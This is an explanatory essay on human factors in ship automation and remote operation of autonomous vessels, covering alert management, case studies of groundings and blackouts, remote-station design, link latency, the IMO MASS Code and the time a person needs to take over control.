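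The safety board blamed the officers' overreliance on the automation, the company's training and the design of the integrated bridge. A better connector would address the loose cable, but the more general remedy is to keep a change of mode visible where the officer looks for as long as it lasts, especially if the equipment made the change by itself. Every instrument that uses the position also needs to receive the status of that position, so that the autopilot can distinguish a satellite fix from an estimate.

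Officers can still lose track of where data come from. The DMAIB study describes users who did not question the closest approach calculated from AIS. When AIS and radar data appear on one screen and usually agree, officers have little reason to remember that AIS relies on what the other ship transmits.

In the second case, the crew could see that something was wrong. On 5 October 2024, the New Zealand naval survey ship HMNZS *Manawanui* was working close to a reef off the Samoan island of Upolu. When the crew tried to turn away, the ship did not respond, and they concluded that the controls for the thrusters, the steerable propellers that drive the ship, had failed. The navy's Court of Inquiry found that the autopilot was still on, holding the ship on a heading towards land. The ship ran aground, caught fire and later sank. All 75 people aboard survived.

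The mode on *Royal Majesty* had changed without a command, and the display looked normal. The crew of *Manawanui* had left the autopilot on, and its effects resembled a fault, so they looked for one. Checking the autopilot panel, which the inquiry regarded as a standard step, would have revealed the error. The inquiry also criticised training, planning and risk management. But a procedure that relies on someone thinking of the autopilot is least likely to work when everyone is already convinced of another explanation.

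One remedy is to design the controls to respond even when the current mode blocks a command. If an officer moves a thruster lever while the autopilot is on, a message beside the lever could show why nothing happens. Alternatively, a large movement of the lever could switch the autopilot off. That would probably have saved *Manawanui*, but someone could also knock the lever by accident and leave the ship with nobody steering. The message is safer when there is time to read it. On an autonomous ship, mode confusion becomes a bigger problem as more functions can pass between software and people during a voyage.

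### Priority, acknowledgement and grouping

The IMO's performance standard for Bridge Alert Management, resolution MSC.302(87) of 2010, sets out how the bridge should present alerts from different instruments. "Alert" is the general term, and "alarm" is one of four alert priorities. The examples below apply these priorities to the container ship in the crossing encounter.

| Priority | What it calls for | Example |
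|---|---|---|
| Emergency alarm | Immediate action, because people or the ship are in immediate danger | A fire has broken out |
| Alarm | Immediate attention and action by the bridge team | The ferry is on a collision course |
| Warning | Immediate attention as a precaution | One of two position receivers has failed |
| Caution | Awareness of something out of the ordinary | A minor sensor gives doubtful readings |

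Alarms and warnings flash and sound, while cautions appear silently. Silencing an alert stops the noise for a short time. Acknowledging it confirms that someone has noticed it, after which the sound ends and the flashing becomes steady. The alert stays on the list until the condition has ended and someone has acknowledged it. A warning that nobody acknowledges can become an alarm.

Under IMO guidelines from 2000, the officer should be able to see the source of every alarm and acknowledge it at the main navigating workstation. This saves walking across the bridge to silence a minor alarm, but it also makes it easy to silence an important one without looking into it. The 2010 standard therefore lets the officer acknowledge an alert at a central panel only if a line of text is enough to judge it. If the officer needs a picture, as with a ship on a collision course, he or she has to go to the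 display that shows it. The central panel sorts alerts by priority and can combine several related ones into a single entry.

Officers on many ships still receive more alerts than they can usefully examine. DMAIB quotes a 2019 survey by the insurer Shipowners' Club in which 45 per cent of respondents agreed that crews silenced alarms without investigating them. Third officers agreed most often, at 60 per cent, compared with 44 per cent of masters. These figures measure respondents' beliefs about what happens on board rather than counting alarms, but they suggest that the practice is widespread.

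A rough calculation shows why officers get into the habit of silencing alerts without looking. Suppose an alert sounds every five minutes, or 48 times in a four-hour watch, and only one alert every four watches requires action. An officer who silences every alert without looking will be right 191 times out of 192. Checking each one for 30 seconds would take 24 minutes of every watch, during which the officer might not be looking out of the window. Unlike reminding officers to investigate every alarm, removing the useless alerts reduces this trade-off.

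In the joint study, officers coped either by disabling alerts or by accepting them routinely. The investigators saw some logic in this in a buoyed channel with a pilot aboard, where alerts are frequent and everyone is watching the water. But they found it difficult to understand in coastal and open waters, where there are fewer alerts and a lone officer might need them. Habit may partly explain it, as may settings that nobody restores after leaving port. Complicated menus and company rules that prescribe the settings also discouraged officers from adjusting them. In DMAIB's *Application and usability of ECDIS* (2021), the heads of both agencies say that groundings since 2008 have repeatedly exposed a significant mismatch between how designers intended electronic charts to work and how watchkeepers used them.

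### Eighteen alarms on the *Viking Sky*

On 23 March 2019 the cruise ship *Viking Sky* lost all power in a storm off Hustadvika, on the Norwegian coast, with more than 1,300 people aboard. It came within about a ship's length of running aground. The engines driving its generators had shut down because their lubricating oil pressure fell too low. According to the Norwegian investigators' interim report, the oil tanks were 28 to 40 per cent full, although the engine manufacturer recommended 68 to 75 per cent.

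The alarm system had detected the problem hours before the blackout, which happened just before 14:00. Between 05:00 and 09:04, it registered 18 low oil level alarms across the running generators. The crew accepted each one, and each cleared within seconds.

Eighteen low-oil alarms in four hours, on several engines, were much stronger evidence of an oil shortage than the first alarm had been, but each was easy to dismiss on its own. When a ship rolls, the oil in a tank runs to one side and the level at the sensor briefly drops, so an engineer could reasonably blame the weather. The return to normal seemed to confirm this, and once an alarm had been both acknowledged and cleared, it disappeared from the active list. Each repetition gave the crew another example of a low-oil alarm that required no action.

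Engineers commonly suppress such alarms with a delay, so that they sound only if the level stays low for, say, 30 seconds. A delay of that length would have removed all 18 alarms here, along with the evidence they provided. A better design would count the brief drops and, after several, raise a single new alert showing how often the level had fallen and on which engines. The crew would then see a trend, which they could less easily attribute to the ship's rolling.

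A better alarm would not have removed the underlying hazard. IIMS's *NSIA report into Viking Sky investigation published* reproduces a recommendation from the investigators that the shipbuilder Fincantieri strengthen its design process for the oil tanks.

### The alarm that checks whether the officer is awake

Unlike the alarms described so far, a bridge navigational watch alarm system sounds when the officer does nothing. The master sets a period of between 3 and 12 minutes. If the officer does not press a reset button or otherwise show activity within that time, a light flashes on the bridge. After another 15 seconds an alarm sounds there, and 15 seconds later a second alarm calls the master or another officer. If nobody responds, the system alerts more of the crew.

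At 12 knots, the container ship covers 2.5 nautical miles in the 12½ minutes before the system summons help on its longest setting, compared with 0.7 miles on its shortest. New ships of 150 gross tonnage and upwards have had to carry the system since July 2011, and older ships followed in stages.

The container ship *NCL Salten* had a watch alarm when it ran aground in Norway on 22 May 2025, a few metres from an inhabited house. The second officer told police that he had fallen asleep while alone on watch, and prosecutors charged him with negligent navigation (SWZ Maritime, *Salvage NCL Salten successful, ship taken to port*, 2025). Norwegian inspectors who boarded the refloated ship confirmed that the alarm was off (The Maritime Executive, *Norway Confirms Bridge Alarms Were Turned Off Before Boxship Grounded*, 2025). It was off both before and during the grounding, and the authorities would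 not let the ship sail until this was corrected (Maritime Danmark, *Flere alvorlige fejl om bord på NCL Salten*). An official of the Norwegian Maritime Authority thought the accident could have been avoided if the alarm had been on (Baird Maritime, *Norwegian probe reveals containership's bridge alarms had been switched off*).

That judgement is hard to dispute, but it concerns the condition of the ship and does not explain why someone would switch the alarm off. The rules already require the alarm to operate whenever the ship is under way at sea, and the IMO's standard allows only the master to change its settings. The problem is also old. The Nautical Institute's *You snooze you lose* (2026) retells an accident, taken from a 2013 British report, in which an officer sitting alone at night fell asleep while the watch alarm was probably off. A designer could make the alarm start automatically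 when the ship gets under way and notify the company ashore if anyone turns it off. Crews might resent the surveillance, but they would find it harder to leave the alarm off unnoticed.

Even a working watch alarm proves little about a supervisor, because it shows only that someone on the bridge can press a button every few minutes. The officers of *Royal Majesty* were awake and plotting positions, and would have passed this test throughout the voyage.

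### What carries over to autonomous ships

Chapter 13 of the MASS Code is based on the principles of Bridge Alert Management and applies them to remote operations centres as well as ships. The IMO adds that each situation requiring attention should raise no more than one alert, "if practicable".

When a satellite receiver fails on a conventional bridge, the chart, the radar, AIS and the autopilot may each raise an alert about the lost position. On an autonomous ship, the navigation system might add another because it is about to leave its operational envelope. Under the new principle, the operator should receive a single alert for the failure. The alert should show, for example, which functions have lost their position data and how long the ship can continue safely, so that the operator can understand the consequences and choose an action.

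To combine alerts this way, the software has to identify which ones share a cause, and it can get this wrong. If it treats the ferry and the fishing boat beyond it as one traffic situation, the operator may acknowledge the alert after checking only the ferry. Independent alerts from two instruments also give the operator better evidence about a vessel than a single combined alert does, unless the display shows which sensors contributed. A cautious designer would combine alerts only when the common cause is certain, and would let the operator open the combined alert to see the original ones.

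The Code also extends alert management to every system needed to operate the ship or the remote centre. On a ship like the *Viking Sky*, the low-oil alarms would then follow the same principles as the navigation alarms. The principle of "one alert for one situation" does not settle whether 18 brief drops in oil level count as one situation or 18, and the Code has no specific rule for alarms that keep clearing themselves, so the designer has to decide.

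Operators will also receive alerts that conventional ships do not have. Examples in the Code include:

- the ship has entered a fallback state, or needs to;
- the ship has left its operational envelope and cannot enter a fallback state;
- a failure has removed a backup, although the function still works;
- a critical system has exceeded its design limits or is about to;
- the remote operations centre has lost power, communications or a workstation.

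Losing a backup does not immediately affect the ship's movements, just as the loss of satellite signals on *Royal Majesty* was invisible from the bridge windows.

An alarm's sound should guide the operator to the workstation that handles the function concerned and shows the cause and supporting information. A collision alarm must be acknowledged at the station used for collision avoidance. Other stations may show the alert for information, but only the operator in charge of the task should be able to silence or acknowledge it there. Every station should show actions taken at the others. These rules make it harder for a colleague to clear an alarm that someone else needed to see. The master should receive alerts at all times, which preserves the master's responsibility but could wake them for minor events unless the designer filters alerts by priority.

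The IMO wants designers to minimise the number of alerts, especially high-priority ones, but sets no maximum. EEMUA 191, guidance for control rooms in the process industries, treats roughly one alarm every ten minutes as a manageable long-term average for one operator. That would be 24 in a four-hour watch, half the number in the earlier calculation. The figure would not transfer directly to ships, since an operator may manage 24 alerts spread over a watch but be overwhelmed if they all arrive within two minutes. An inspector could still check alert counts against such a figure, both on average and at the busiest moment.

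## What a remote operator sees and controls

Suppose the container ship in the crossing encounter has nobody on its bridge, and an operator supervises it from a remote operations centre. Everything the operator knows about the ferry comes through a chain of equipment. Radar, AIS and cameras on the ship detect the ferry. An onboard computer compresses the video, adds the ship's position, heading and engine data, and sends everything over a mobile network or a satellite. A server ashore unpacks the data and sends it to the operator's screens.

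If the operator orders a turn, the command travels back over the link to the ship's control system, which moves the rudder. The operator can confirm the turn only after the ship's sensors have measured it and the new data has reached the shore.

An officer on the bridge also depends on instruments but can check them against the view from the window. The operator ashore has to check one instrument against another, and a fault in the link to the ship can affect all of them at once.

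### What stays behind on the ship

Officers handle a ship partly by feel. They notice the hull slamming into waves, hear changes in the engine and sense how slowly a loaded ship responds to the rudder. They can also see most of the horizon by turning their heads. Researchers call the skill based on these cues "ship sense". An operator ashore does not sense these cues directly and receives only what someone has chosen to measure and transmit.

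In *From desk to field*, Man, Lundh and colleagues (2015) observed four master mariners and a ship's engineer, with an average of ten years at sea, running a simulated shore centre for two days. The trials were part of MUNIN, an EU project on unmanned bulk carriers. The operator on duty watched six ships, each with its own dashboard of nine panels. Each panel had a flag that was green when all was well, yellow when something needed attention and red when it needed immediate action. The workstation also had an electronic chart, a weather chart and a display of the ship's movements. For precise manoeuvres, the operator and a captain went to a separate room that had a joystick.

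The participants worked through five scenarios: two engine faults, an encounter with a ship that broke the collision regulations, heavy weather in which the automatic routing failed, and a passage through a channel to an anchorage where a crew took over. They thought aloud as they worked, and the researchers interviewed them after each scenario.

Some alarms failed to sound. Others sounded late because their thresholds were badly chosen, and one operator missed an alarm while busy with several tasks. In the collision scenario, the operator tried to solve the problem alone and called the captain late. The captain, who had not been following the ship, then had to work out what was happening before deciding what to do. Participants felt the absence of wave motion and engine noise, and one had no sense of urgency although events were moving fast.

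More accurate data might not give a remote operator the sense of urgency felt on board. The operator can see from a wave height figure that the weather is getting worse, but a rolling deck also makes people act. Man and colleagues recommended alarms that show how a value is changing, and suggested that alarm thresholds suitable on board may trigger too late for an operator ashore, who first needs time to understand the situation. They also proposed adding sound and vibration.

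It is hard to say how much of the trouble came from working ashore, because some of the software was unfinished and malfunctioned, the participants had only a few hours to learn it, and nobody ran the same scenarios on an ordinary bridge for comparison. But similar complaints appear in later work. Man and Persson (2026), in *Human Factors Challenges in Future Remote Operations for Electrified Short-Sea Ro-Ro Ferries*, describe the loss of physical cues for engineers as well as navigators, fragmented interfaces, floods of alarms, unreliable connections, and fatigue from watching many screens.

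### Copying the bridge or rebuilding the view

Man and colleagues concluded that a shore centre should not imitate a ship's bridge, but the centre for *Estelle*, a small autonomous passenger ferry in Stockholm, at least partly imitates one. New Atlas reports that operators in Trondheim, Norway, some 600 kilometres away, started and monitored a crossing on a duplicate of the ferry's bridge system, with extra screens showing camera views all around the vessel. Staff in the ferry's cabin could intervene if necessary.

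If a shore console copies the bridge console, people on board and ashore see the same controls under the same names, so they can discuss a problem more easily, and an officer who moves ashore has less to relearn. However, the bridge console's designers could assume that the officer would also be able to look out of a window. Cameras replace some of that view ashore, but they don't replace what the officer heard or felt on board.

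Gusev and colleagues at the Shore Control Lab of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) tried to recreate more of the experience with a workstation called Prometheus. According to Ocean Autonomy Cluster's *Situation awareness by design*, they took it through seven design cycles, starting with a single screen in a van and ending with a cockpit that has a 225-degree panorama, directional sound, and controls that give feedback by touch. In each cycle they used operators' comments, usability tests and biometric measurements. They tried the workstation on *milliAmpere1*, a small experimental ferry.

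An arc of 225 degrees matches the field of view that SOLAS requires from the conning position, where an officer directs a conventional ship. It extends from straight ahead to slightly behind the beam on each side. It would include the ferry in the crossing encounter, 45 degrees off the bow, but not a vessel overtaking from astern, and the operator ashore cannot step out onto the bridge wing to look for one.

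The Ocean Autonomy Cluster reports that users of the workstation had substantially better situation awareness and a lower mental load. It does not give the number of participants or the size of the improvement. The final cockpit also combines several new features, so a comparison with the single screen would not show whether the panorama, the sound or the controls helped most.

*Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) describes a trial in which another group of five experts used Prometheus with an added interface. Each played a captain responsible for ten ferries. When one ferry developed an anomaly, the expert had to monitor it and, if necessary, take control at the station. The participants overrode a real vessel, and the researchers interviewed them about situation awareness, workload, trust and the clarity of the interface. This was a formative study with only five participants, each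 concentrating on an anomaly they had been told to expect, so it cannot show how often a supervisor would notice one during a quiet watch.

### The parts of a remote control station

These stations have no standard layout. Gernez, Mallam and colleagues note that the maritime industry lacks dedicated design guidelines for remote centres, and they propose a framework for arranging the consoles and screens. Still, a station that lets someone both supervise and steer needs roughly the following parts.

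| Part | Use in the crossing encounter | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Camera view | Shows what kind of vessel the ferry is and whether it is turning | Glare, spray or a blind spot hides a vessel |
| Chart and radar | Show the ferry's bearing and range, and the depth of water available for a turn | A false satellite position puts the ship in the wrong place on the chart |
| Machinery status | Shows whether the engine and steering can carry out the turn | A normal reading may be out of date |
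| Control indicator | Shows whether software, the operator or someone on board is steering | If it is easy to overlook, the operator may move a lever that has no effect |
| Link status | Shows the delay, the data losses and the age of the picture | A strong signal does not prove that the picture is current |
| Control levers | Order a new heading, speed or rudder angle | They may give no feel for how the ship is responding |

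People who work with small uncrewed vessels know several of these problems. Lynch (2025) interviewed 11 operators and specialists for *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Southampton. One described taking a vessel through an anchorage with "useless" cameras as the most stressful moment of their career. Another had seen satellite positions up to a mile out in parts of the eastern Mediterranean, and checked for such errors by comparing the echo sounder reading with the charted depth. If the chart shows 200 metres and the sounder shows 10, something is wrong. The officers of *Royal Majesty* could have made the same comparison. A designer can make it easier by displaying the two depths side by side.

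Researchers can find out which of these displays operators rely on by recording where operators look, or by stopping the exercise and asking them. The best-known way of asking is the situation awareness global assessment technique (SAGAT), which dates from 1988. The experimenter freezes a simulation at random moments, hides the screens and asks questions that have correct answers. If the crossing encounter stopped at the five-minute mark, the experimenter might ask where the ferry is (north-east at 2.8 nautical miles), which ship must give way (the container ship) and how close the two will pass if neither turns (practically zero). These questions test perception, comprehension and projection in turn, so a wrong answer shows which of the three failed.

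Because the stops are random, participants cannot prepare for them. But the technique partly tests memory. An operator who has forgotten the exact range may still know where to read it, and would do so in real work.

Kawashima, Itoh and colleagues modified the technique in *Analysis of Situation Awareness of Remote Ship Operator Using Simulator*. They stopped a Japanese simulator at planned points and asked participants what information they needed and what they intended to do. The simulated 16.5-metre ship followed waypoints automatically until the remote system broke down and the front view disappeared. After the interview, the participant had to steer by hand towards the next waypoint. The automatic system took over again once the view had returned and the ship was back on its route. A second breakdown ended the exercise.

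Two of the three participants spent between 72 and 92 per cent of their time looking at the front view. The other spent less than a third of the time on it and relied more on the chart and the ship's data. After the first breakdown, the share of time spent looking at the chart rose from 34 to 52 per cent for one participant, from 3 to 12 for another and from 15 to 22 for the third. When the researchers asked how to stay safe if the picture never came back, the answer was to centre the rudder and stop.

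This is a sensible response for a small boat with room around it, but it would not be safe everywhere. The participants also became more interested in the chart only after they had lost the picture, and knowing the ship's position beforehand would have been more useful. A designer could place the chart beside the main view, since Kawashima and colleagues found that theirs was too far away. They also noted that the simulator had no rear view and that the joystick was difficult to use with so little physical feedback.

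The study had only three participants. All came from the institute that ran it, and only one held a ship's officer's licence. The modified questions also did not produce a score, which is the main advantage of the original technique. The study shows what the participants looked at and considered important, but not whether they had understood the traffic correctly.

### Delay, bandwidth and a frozen picture

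Bandwidth is the amount of data a link can carry per second. A compressed high-definition video stream typically takes several megabits per second, while the positions, courses and speeds of 50 nearby vessels take less than a hundredth of that. So when a link weakens, video quality usually drops first. Designers can lower the resolution, send fewer images per second or drop some cameras to leave room for radar targets, alerts and commands.

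Latency is the delay before data arrives. Bokern (2025), of the German Aerospace Center, presented measurements of four camera streams on two mobile networks. The average latency was 63 to 86 milliseconds on Telekom's 5G network and 85 to 131 milliseconds on Vodafone's LTE network. Both ranges were far below the comparison limits of 2.5 seconds for video and one second for remote control.

At 12 knots, the container ship moves 6.2 metres per second, or 0.8 metres during a delay of 131 milliseconds. At the two limits, the operator sees a picture that is 2.5 seconds old, and the command takes another second to reach the ship. The ship moves 22 metres in those 3.5 seconds, not counting the operator's reaction time. This hardly matters while the ferry is miles away, but a ship approaching a quay at one knot moves 1.8 metres during the same delay, which may be all the space left.

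Delay also makes direct steering harder. An operator who moves the lever and sees no response may move it further. By the time the screen shows the ship responding, the ship is already turning too fast, and the operator overcorrects the other way. The operator can instead set a heading or a waypoint and leave the rudder to the onboard autopilot, which receives its measurements with almost no delay. The operator then gives up fine control, which may be needed most in a harbour.

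Lost data was the bigger problem in Bokern's measurements. Data travels in small packets, and the 5G network lost 3 to 5 per cent of them on average, while the LTE network lost 15 to 24 per cent. Bokern attributes interrupted video and dropped connections to these losses. The signal also weakened near dry docks and cranes, and the link became less reliable when two control centres used it at once. A certificate can therefore list an excellent average delay even if the video keeps breaking up in the part of the harbour where the operator needs it.

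A frozen picture is more dangerous than a slightly delayed one. If the video stops for a minute and the operator does not notice, the container ship moves 370 metres and the ferry comes about 520 metres closer. The freeze is especially hard to spot on a collision course because the ferry's bearing is steady, so even in a live picture it would stay at almost the same point on the screen and grow only slowly. The designer can guard against this by putting a running clock on the image and showing either a clear warning or a blank screen when the image is too old. One of Lynch's interviewees wanted the same for other data, because knowing their age helps an operator judge whether they are still valid.

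The ship must also have a plan for losing the link completely. The survey vessel in Lynch's thesis holds its position or returns to a safe area. This safeguard can also be a nuisance. One interviewee said that a vessel in a swell lost its line of sight to the satellite, and that switching between satellite and 4G sometimes made it stop and hold position. An urban ferry may be better off finishing its short crossing and waiting at the dock. Neither plan suits the container ship, which cannot stop quickly or hold its position in a traffic lane. If the link fails just before the turn, the ship has to avoid the ferry by itself. A ship that depends on the operator to avoid collisions therefore needs a much more reliable link than one that can avoid them by itself.

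### Checking a centre before it opens

CRIOP (crisis intervention and operability analysis) is a Norwegian method for checking whether people can run a control room safely in normal operation and in a crisis. It dates from 1990 and was originally meant for offshore oil and gas. *CRIOP* (Johnsen, Thieme and colleagues, 2025) updates the method to cover remote operation and artificial intelligence, and reports its use on *Estelle*.

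The method has two main parts. The first is a checklist of yes-or-no questions about topics such as alarms, layout, working environment, procedures and training. For example, reviewers check whether operators can reach the radio and telephones from their seats. An appendix on artificial intelligence adds a question about whether at least one display shows the system's status from inputs the AI has not filtered. For the container ship, this could be the plain radar picture, which may show the fishing boat beyond the ferry even if the navigation software has filtered it out.

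In the second part, experienced operators, designers and managers work through a possible accident. They draw a diagram with a row for each person or system and time running from left to right, then mark the critical decisions and discuss what could go wrong at each. Johnsen and colleagues provide scenarios for autonomous ferries, including a fire, a passenger overboard, a fast boat that hits the ferry from behind in a blind spot, and a lost connection.

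In the lost-connection scenario, the group might suppose that the container ship's link fails a minute before the turn. It would then have to work out when the operator finds out, whether the ship received the last command, and who warns the ferry. The group records each unanswered question as a weak point, with an action and a person responsible for it.

Park, Johnsen and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Remote Operations of Automated Passenger Ferries*, used the method to examine how a centre might manage several ferries. They also address questions beyond the operator's screens, such as who will look after the passengers when no crew is aboard. *Designing HMI for remote operation of urban autonomous ferries with CRIOP* traces the need for a new operator interface to a public trial of the ferry *milliAmpere2* in 2022.

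The scenarios are probably the more valuable part, because a control room can pass every checklist item and still leave the operator with too little time. But the scenarios rely on people who know the work, and few people have yet run a centre for autonomous ships. Ship's officers can say what they would do on a bridge, and oil-platform operators can say what they would do in a control room, but both may be wrong about the new job. A group already discussing a lost link also can't show that an operator working alone would notice it.

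Lynch's thesis examines the planned operation of an uncrewed survey vessel task by task, using training material, design documents, software tests and reviews by three experts. Lynch broke the operator's work into 421 small operations, such as checking a camera or changing the speed, and considered which kinds of error were plausible for each. An operator could, for instance, skip a check or perform the right action on the wrong control. Lynch then rated the likelihood and consequences of each error and looked for a design change that would prevent it. This procedure is called the systematic human error reduction and prediction approach (SHERPA).

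Of the 421 operations, 55 (13 per cent) were part of a survey that went to plan, and most of those were checks. The other 366 arose only when something went wrong. The operator would therefore practise only a small part of the job most of the time, and would get no warning before having to do the rest.

Lynch identified 510 possible errors. In a third of them, the operator failed to act, for example by not taking manual control. About 94 per cent of the errors were rated low in likelihood, but 77 of the 510 could endanger the vessel. These included failing to watch the cameras for hazards and failing to check the charted depth after the depth sensor had broken. The ratings come from experts' judgement, not counts from real voyages, so they are better for deciding what to fix first than for estimating how often accidents will happen.

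Lynch grouped the most important errors into 46 types and proposed a remedy for each. Some remedies change the controls. If the operator might alter the speed instead of the heading, the designer can separate and label the two inputs and have the system ask for confirmation before sending the command. Confirmation takes time in an emergency, though, and people soon learn to click through it. About half of the remedies involve prompts, such as regular reminders to check every camera. Each is reasonable by itself, but a designer would have to test them as a set, because together they could recreate the alarm problem of the conventional bridge and lead the operator to dismiss reminders out of habit.

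Lynch's analysis does not list a lost connection as an error, because it covers only what operators do or fail to do. When the connection is lost, the vessel enters a safe mode automatically and the operator can do little. A CRIOP group can examine this case, while Lynch's analysis is better at catching two buttons that are too close together. A centre would benefit from using both before testing the finished station with operators.

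### Connectivity and the remote station in the MASS Code

In chapter 17 of the MASS Code, the IMO calls for a link good enough for safe operation in all the conditions the ship is meant to work in, taking account of bandwidth, delay, reliability and data integrity. The ship's operator should set requirements for each phase of the voyage and each mode of operation, then monitor the link against them. If the link falls short, the ship should respond, if necessary by entering a fallback state. The Code itself sets no maximum delay or data loss.

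A delay of 3.5 seconds may be harmless in open water and far too long at a quay, so a single worldwide limit would make little sense. But without a fixed limit, a shipowner can propose a generous one, and the flag state needs enough expertise to challenge it. Inspectors should at least ask for limits on lost data and on the age of the picture, because an average delay would have hidden the main fault in Bokern's measurements.

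Under paragraph 17.2.5, the link should keep its full capacity after any single failure. A ship that used Bokern's 5G network as its main link and the LTE network as its backup would probably not meet this requirement, because the LTE link lost a fifth of its packets. The Code also calls for data to be ranked so that the most important still gets through when capacity drops. Bokern's guidelines contained such a ranking, but the test set-up did not yet use it. For the container ship, commands and collision alerts should clearly come before high-resolution video. Whether a low-quality picture should come before detailed engine data is less obvious, and may depend on whether the ship is in a harbour or in the middle of an ocean.

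Paragraphs 18.2.2 to 18.2.4 cover the centre, the station and what operators must be able to do there. The centre needs protection against intruders, enough qualified staff and tamper-proof storage for its data. Its failure should not endanger the ship. The station should give operators "sufficient and accurate data and information" and remain compatible with the ship's equipment after updates. Operators should be able to see the state of the link, which systems they can control and where control currently lies. They should also know when the ship or the centre leaves the operational envelope. A separate paragraph covers how control passes safely from one place to another.

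An inspector can check most of these points by disconnecting a cable or switching off a workstation. The word "sufficient" is harder to test. These paragraphs set no minimum field of view and don't mention sound or motion, so a station with one forward camera and a station like Prometheus could both be presented as sufficient. According to paragraph 18.2.3, the station's location should not affect its ability to control the ship. Read strictly, this would rule out a noticeable delay, and delay grows with distance on most links. A more practical reading is that the operator should be able to do the job as safely from the station as from the ship. A flag state could test this by running the same encounters in both places.

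## Handing control back to a person in time

Even with a good station, an operator needs enough time to use it. In a handover, the autonomous navigation system detects a problem it cannot solve and signals a person to take control. In a takeover, the person notices the problem unprompted and steps in. Handovers are easier to plan because the system initiates them, so its designer can work out beforehand how early the signal has to come.

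### Seven stages and a deadline

A handover has seven stages:

1. The system detects the problem.
2. It raises an alert.
3. The person notices the alert and, if necessary, goes to the controls.
4. The person builds situation awareness.
5. The person decides what to do.
6. The person gives the command.
7. The ship responds.

The handover succeeds only if the time to danger, counted from when the problem arises, is longer than all seven stages together:

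time to danger > detect + alert + notice + understand + decide + act + ship's response

If the software detects a problem three minutes late, an officer who understands the situation in ten seconds cannot recover the lost time. If it detects nothing, no handover begins, and the ship depends on a person noticing the problem and taking over. Cheng, Veitch and colleagues (2024) ran a simulator experiment with 32 people, reported in *Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations*. They found that the available time affected performance more than any other factor they varied, including task complexity.

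If the container ship, still doing 12 knots, meets a tanker coming head-on at 14 knots, they close at 26 knots. A warning at 6 nautical miles then comes about 14 minutes before they would collide, and one at 2 nautical miles less than 5 minutes before.

The person has less time than that, because the container ship must turn early enough to clear the tanker. Both ships should turn to starboard under the collision regulations, but a cautious designer assumes that the tanker will do nothing. If the container ship turns 40 degrees and has to pass at least half a mile clear, it must be on its new heading while the ships are still 1.6 miles apart, 3.7 minutes before they would have met. The person therefore has 10.2 minutes to get the ship onto that heading after a warning at 6 miles, but only one minute after a warning at 2 miles.

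The following table gives plausible times for the stages after the alert. The first row draws on the research discussed below, and the others are assumptions.

| Stage | Operator already at the controls | Master called from elsewhere on board |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the alert, reach the controls and understand | 20 seconds | 3 minutes |
| Decide | 15 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Give the command | 10 seconds | 10 seconds |
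| Ship turns | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Total | 1 minute 45 seconds | 4 minutes 25 seconds |

Subtracting these totals from the time before the deadline gives the margin:

| Distance between the ships at the warning | Operator already at the controls | Master called from elsewhere on board |
|---|---|---|
| 6 miles | 8.4 minutes to spare | 5.8 minutes to spare |
| 4 miles | 3.8 minutes to spare | 1.2 minutes to spare |
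| 3 miles | 1.5 minutes to spare | 1.1 minutes too late |
| 2 miles | 0.8 minutes too late | 3.5 minutes too late |

With a warning at 2 miles, the container ship would finish turning only 12 seconds before the collision, when the ships were about 160 metres apart. A designer who counted only the time to the collision would conclude that this warning gave the master just enough time.

### Early warnings and false alarms

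Earlier warnings give the master more time to act, but they also produce more unnecessary calls, because many encounters that look dangerous resolve themselves. Suppose that over a week 20 ships come within 6 miles on a course that would bring them too close, and 17 of them alter course before they are 3 miles away. A system that warns at 6 miles would call the master 20 times, 17 of them unnecessarily. A system that warns at 3 miles would make only the three necessary calls, but in a head-on meeting like the one above, the master would be about a minute too late.

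Unnecessary calls also make the later stages slower. A master who has been called to the bridge 17 times without being needed will probably walk there more slowly the next time, much as officers learn to silence alarms without looking.

Designers can reduce the conflict by giving the warning in steps. *Three-Stage Predictive Warning System for Human Takeover in Automated Inland Vessels* (2024) proposes such a system for river traffic. On the container ship, the first step might be a silent message at 6 miles to an officer who is awake, and the second an alarm in the cabin at 4 miles. The message would cause little disturbance if the tanker then turned away. It would also do little to alert a sleeping officer, so the alarm has to come early enough for someone who missed the message.

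Other handovers can be planned. If the operational envelope ends at the approach to a port, the system can announce the handover hours ahead. Fog is less predictable, and a sensor may fail without warning. The time budget matters most for these unplanned handovers.

### How long a called master needs

The best evidence on people who are away from the controls comes from ordinary ships. For *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (2025), Wróbel, Formela and colleagues at Gdynia Maritime University in Poland surveyed 47 master mariners about being called to the bridge by a junior officer. To the master, a ship run by other officers is a little like an autonomous one, because it operates without the master until something goes wrong, and the master then has to find out quickly what has happened.

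The masters said they needed an average of 2.9 minutes in an emergency to reach the bridge and understand the situation well enough to make decisions, and 6.1 minutes for a routine call. Masters with more experience did not report shorter times.

In their most recent emergency, respondents reported needing 3.2 of the 10.3 minutes available to take charge, and in their most stressful one, 3.1 of 8.1 minutes. Wróbel and colleagues infer that masters respond in much the same way whatever the urgency, and judge how urgent the situation is only once they are on the bridge. This seems plausible for emergencies, but the much longer time for routine calls suggests that masters do distinguish those from emergencies.

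On these averages, a master in a stressful emergency has about five minutes left to decide, act and wait for the ship to respond. More worryingly, nine of the 47 gave five minutes for an emergency, and the longest answer was ten. In the head-on example, a master who needs five minutes must get the warning at 4.4 miles, and one who needs ten must get it at 6.5. The warning at 6 miles left the average master almost six minutes to spare, but it would be too late for the slowest.

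Masters who arrive on an ordinary bridge also get help from the officer that software may not provide. In the most stressful emergencies, 27 of 37 respondents rated the officer's briefing as effective. Only 18 said the same of the messages and alarms from the bridge equipment, and 11 rated them as ineffective. An officer can mention that the other ship has not answered the radio, or that the radar has been unreliable all night. If the software calls the master to an empty bridge, building situation awareness may well take longer than the survey suggests. The three minutes include the walk to the bridge, so it may take less time for a remote operator who is already in the control room.

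The survey also shows how a designer's list of possible handovers can be incomplete. No respondent mentioned fire when asked for the most frequent reasons for a call, but some did when asked about their most stressful experience.

### Why the 20-second figure is so much lower

According to *Foundation models on the bridge*, the first experiments on highly automated inland vessels suggest that people already at the controls will need more than 20 seconds to take over, even in simplified scenarios. These people do not have to wake up, dress or climb stairs first. The figure is best read as a minimum for a simple case, and an operator who was busy with another ship could easily need longer.

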